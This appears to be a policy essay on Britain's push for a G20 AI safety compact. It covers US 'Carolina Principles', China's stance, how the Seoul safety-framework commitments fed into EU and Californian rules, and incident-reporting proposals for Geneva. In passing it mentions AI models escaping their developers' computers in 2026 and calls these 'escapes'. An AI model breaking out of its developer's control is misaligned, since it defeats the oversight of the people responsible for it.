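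Burnham and his team worked on the principles over the weekend before he presented them, according to a Politico analysis relayed by the Greek news site Enikos. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said they still needed a lot of work. An unnamed Labour MP called the approach a mess and said neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted. Burnham hopes to agree safeguards at a summit in November 2027, but he told the MPs that date would be too late.

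Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that success depends on American and Chinese participation. The G20 works by consensus, so Britain would need both governments there in any case. The first obstacle is the American "Carolina Principles", which ministers from all G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed in North Carolina on 2 September 2026. Eastland, in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, describes the principles as a call to regulate sector by sector and avoid new regulatory bodies for AI. Leaders are due to adopt them formally in Florida, just before Britain takes over the G20 presidency.

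The wording leaves Britain some room to argue for the compact. MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* quotes the promise to use existing sector rules "where appropriate" and adds that new regulation should deal with what those rules cannot. No bank or medicines regulator covers a model that breaks out of its developer's computers, so a British negotiator can argue that the compact fills that gap. Australia, Canada, Germany, Türkiye and the European Commission all belong to the G20 and signed the September call nineteen days later, so they evidently saw no contradiction.

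Washington could probably accept the first and fourth principles as they stand. The third is much harder to accept. Independent assessment of an American developer might mean foreign testers, and in the month the Carolina Principles appeared, the White House asked American companies to keep new models from Britain's institute. At the North Carolina meeting, the US argued that governments should write rules only for "novel" situations, according to The Straits Times' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G-20 tech meeting*. But the US treasury secretary took part in the Paris meeting of 9 November, so the administration is at least willing to join the talks.

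China readily endorses texts that are vague and put no duties on Chinese companies, such as those from the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi summits and the Carolina Principles. It did not endorse the ministers' statement at Seoul. Eastland reports that in the week of the G20 meeting, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television accused the United States of using safety to control the technology, and criticised Anthropic for keeping its strongest models from China. Beijing may therefore ask for access to American models in return for transparency. Britain cannot offer that because it does not control those models.

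People close to the British government described a two-stage plan to Politico. The first stage would be technical standards that companies largely police themselves, and the second would be a formal agreement on regulation. The United States, China or both would probably resist the agreement, and one of the sources spoke of a "coalition of the willing". If such a coalition makes the agreement, its members will be much the same as those of the September call, with Britain added.

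Many of the smaller states most interested in the compact, including Norway, Finland, Singapore, Switzerland and Kenya, do not belong to the G20. Kenya has an indirect voice through the African Union, and Finland through the EU. The G20 president chooses which guests to invite, so Norway, Singapore and Switzerland should ask London early. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate for Britain at the G20, told Politico that the meetings of leaders' envoys in December or January and in March tend to shape what the summit can agree.

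### Do declarations become law?

Defenders of declarations argue that governments agree first on words, then on practice, and finally on rules. A few declarations have followed this path. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, and the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both use nearly the same wording. This is good evidence of influence, because two sets of drafters are unlikely to have written such similar long sentences independently. But a definition is easy to copy because no company loses money when governments adopt it.

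Critics argue that signing declarations takes the place of acting. The Deccan Herald opinion article *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* compares AI with cars, which killed thousands of people before seat belts became compulsory in the 1960s. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) blames the political economy of AI, in which the leading countries put national advantage first, and advises governments to prepare now for the coordination that a crisis might make possible. The summer of 2026 was a mild test of that advice. Within four months, the escapes led to the September call and the Paris Declaration, neither of which was binding.

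Company safety frameworks are the best commitment to trace, because they appear both in the Seoul commitments and in law.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes a safety framework |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes one; EU negotiators settle the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk |
| February 2024 | A California senator introduces SB 1047, which would make developers write safety protocols |
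| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes a framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise frameworks at Seoul |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| February 2025 | The Seoul deadline; Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish in the last days before it |
| July 2025 | Drafters finish the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a framework |
| September 2025 | The governor signs SB 53, which makes large developers publish and follow one |

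The first four rows make it unlikely that the Seoul summit produced both laws, although the last five alone might suggest it did. Three leading developers had frameworks before the summit, and a Californian bill already included a similar requirement. The EU had settled its duty to assess and reduce risks five months before Seoul. Britain had asked companies to publish their safety policies before Bletchley, so the summit series may have encouraged the second and third frameworks, but not Anthropic's, which came first.

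The Seoul summit's clearest effect was on companies that had no safety framework. Several published one in the week before the deadline, which suggests that the deadline prompted them. By March 2025, twelve of the twenty signers had published frameworks. The other eight missed the deadline and faced no penalty.

The Seoul summit affected California's law indirectly at most. In the findings of SB 53, legislators describe safety frameworks as a practice that major developers had already adopted voluntarily. The summit had made that practice more common, which probably made the law easier to defend, but the legislators could have made the same point by citing only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

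The link to the EU's Code is more direct. The AI Act requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it organises codes of practice, so the drafters had a legal reason to look at the Seoul commitments. The Code also bars a company from going ahead when a model's risks are unacceptable, a rule the Act does not spell out. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised much the same, but so had Anthropic in 2023, and the drafters could have taken the idea from either. Records of the drafting meetings might show which.

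SB 53 does not say when a framework must require the developer to stop. The strongest promise made at Seoul therefore became part of a voluntary European code but not of any American statute. Signing at Seoul also did not predict much about whether a company would accept outside supervision, since Meta signed there, published a framework, and then refused to sign the European code.

Britain's record supports the critics. It started the summit series and still has no frontier AI bill. South Korea, which hosted the Seoul summit with Britain, passed its AI Basic Act seven months later, but its parliament had been working on AI bills for years. A declaration seems to help most in countries that are already drafting a law and can use the declaration to support it.

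### Geneva, June 2027

The next summit in the series is in Geneva, a month after the UN dialogue in New York and five months before Manchester. LaForge and Orr want smaller states to have settled their red lines by the Geneva summit. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that scientists and former officials launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026, but with less than a month left they have not done so.

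A narrow agreement has better prospects. According to ChannelNews, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested at the Security Council meeting in September that countries start with targeted agreements every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. Most countries have already given up biological weapons by treaty, including any designed with AI. A Geneva text would add something only if it required specific steps from developers, such as testing each frontier model for the ability to help design these weapons and giving the results to a named body. American and Chinese companies could both accept such a requirement more easily than general inspection, because neither government wants terrorists to have that help.

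Incident reporting is the other good candidate. It appears in the September call, the Paris Declaration and Burnham's principles, and it needs no new institution. What it lacks so far is an actor, a date and a checker. A Swiss or Kenyan delegate could propose a paragraph like this one:

"By 31 December 2027, each signing government will name an office that receives reports of serious AI incidents at any hour. Within 72 hours of learning of an incident, it will send a first notice to every other signing government that the incident could affect. Each June, the OECD will publish which governments have named an office and how many notices each has sent."

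Signers would still need an exception for secrets, and the OECD would have to agree to take on the work. The United States might refuse to sign, in which case the notices would cover only what the other governments learn from their own hospitals, banks and water companies. In the case of Australia's health portal in June 2026, such a notice would have been enough for other countries to check their own portals.
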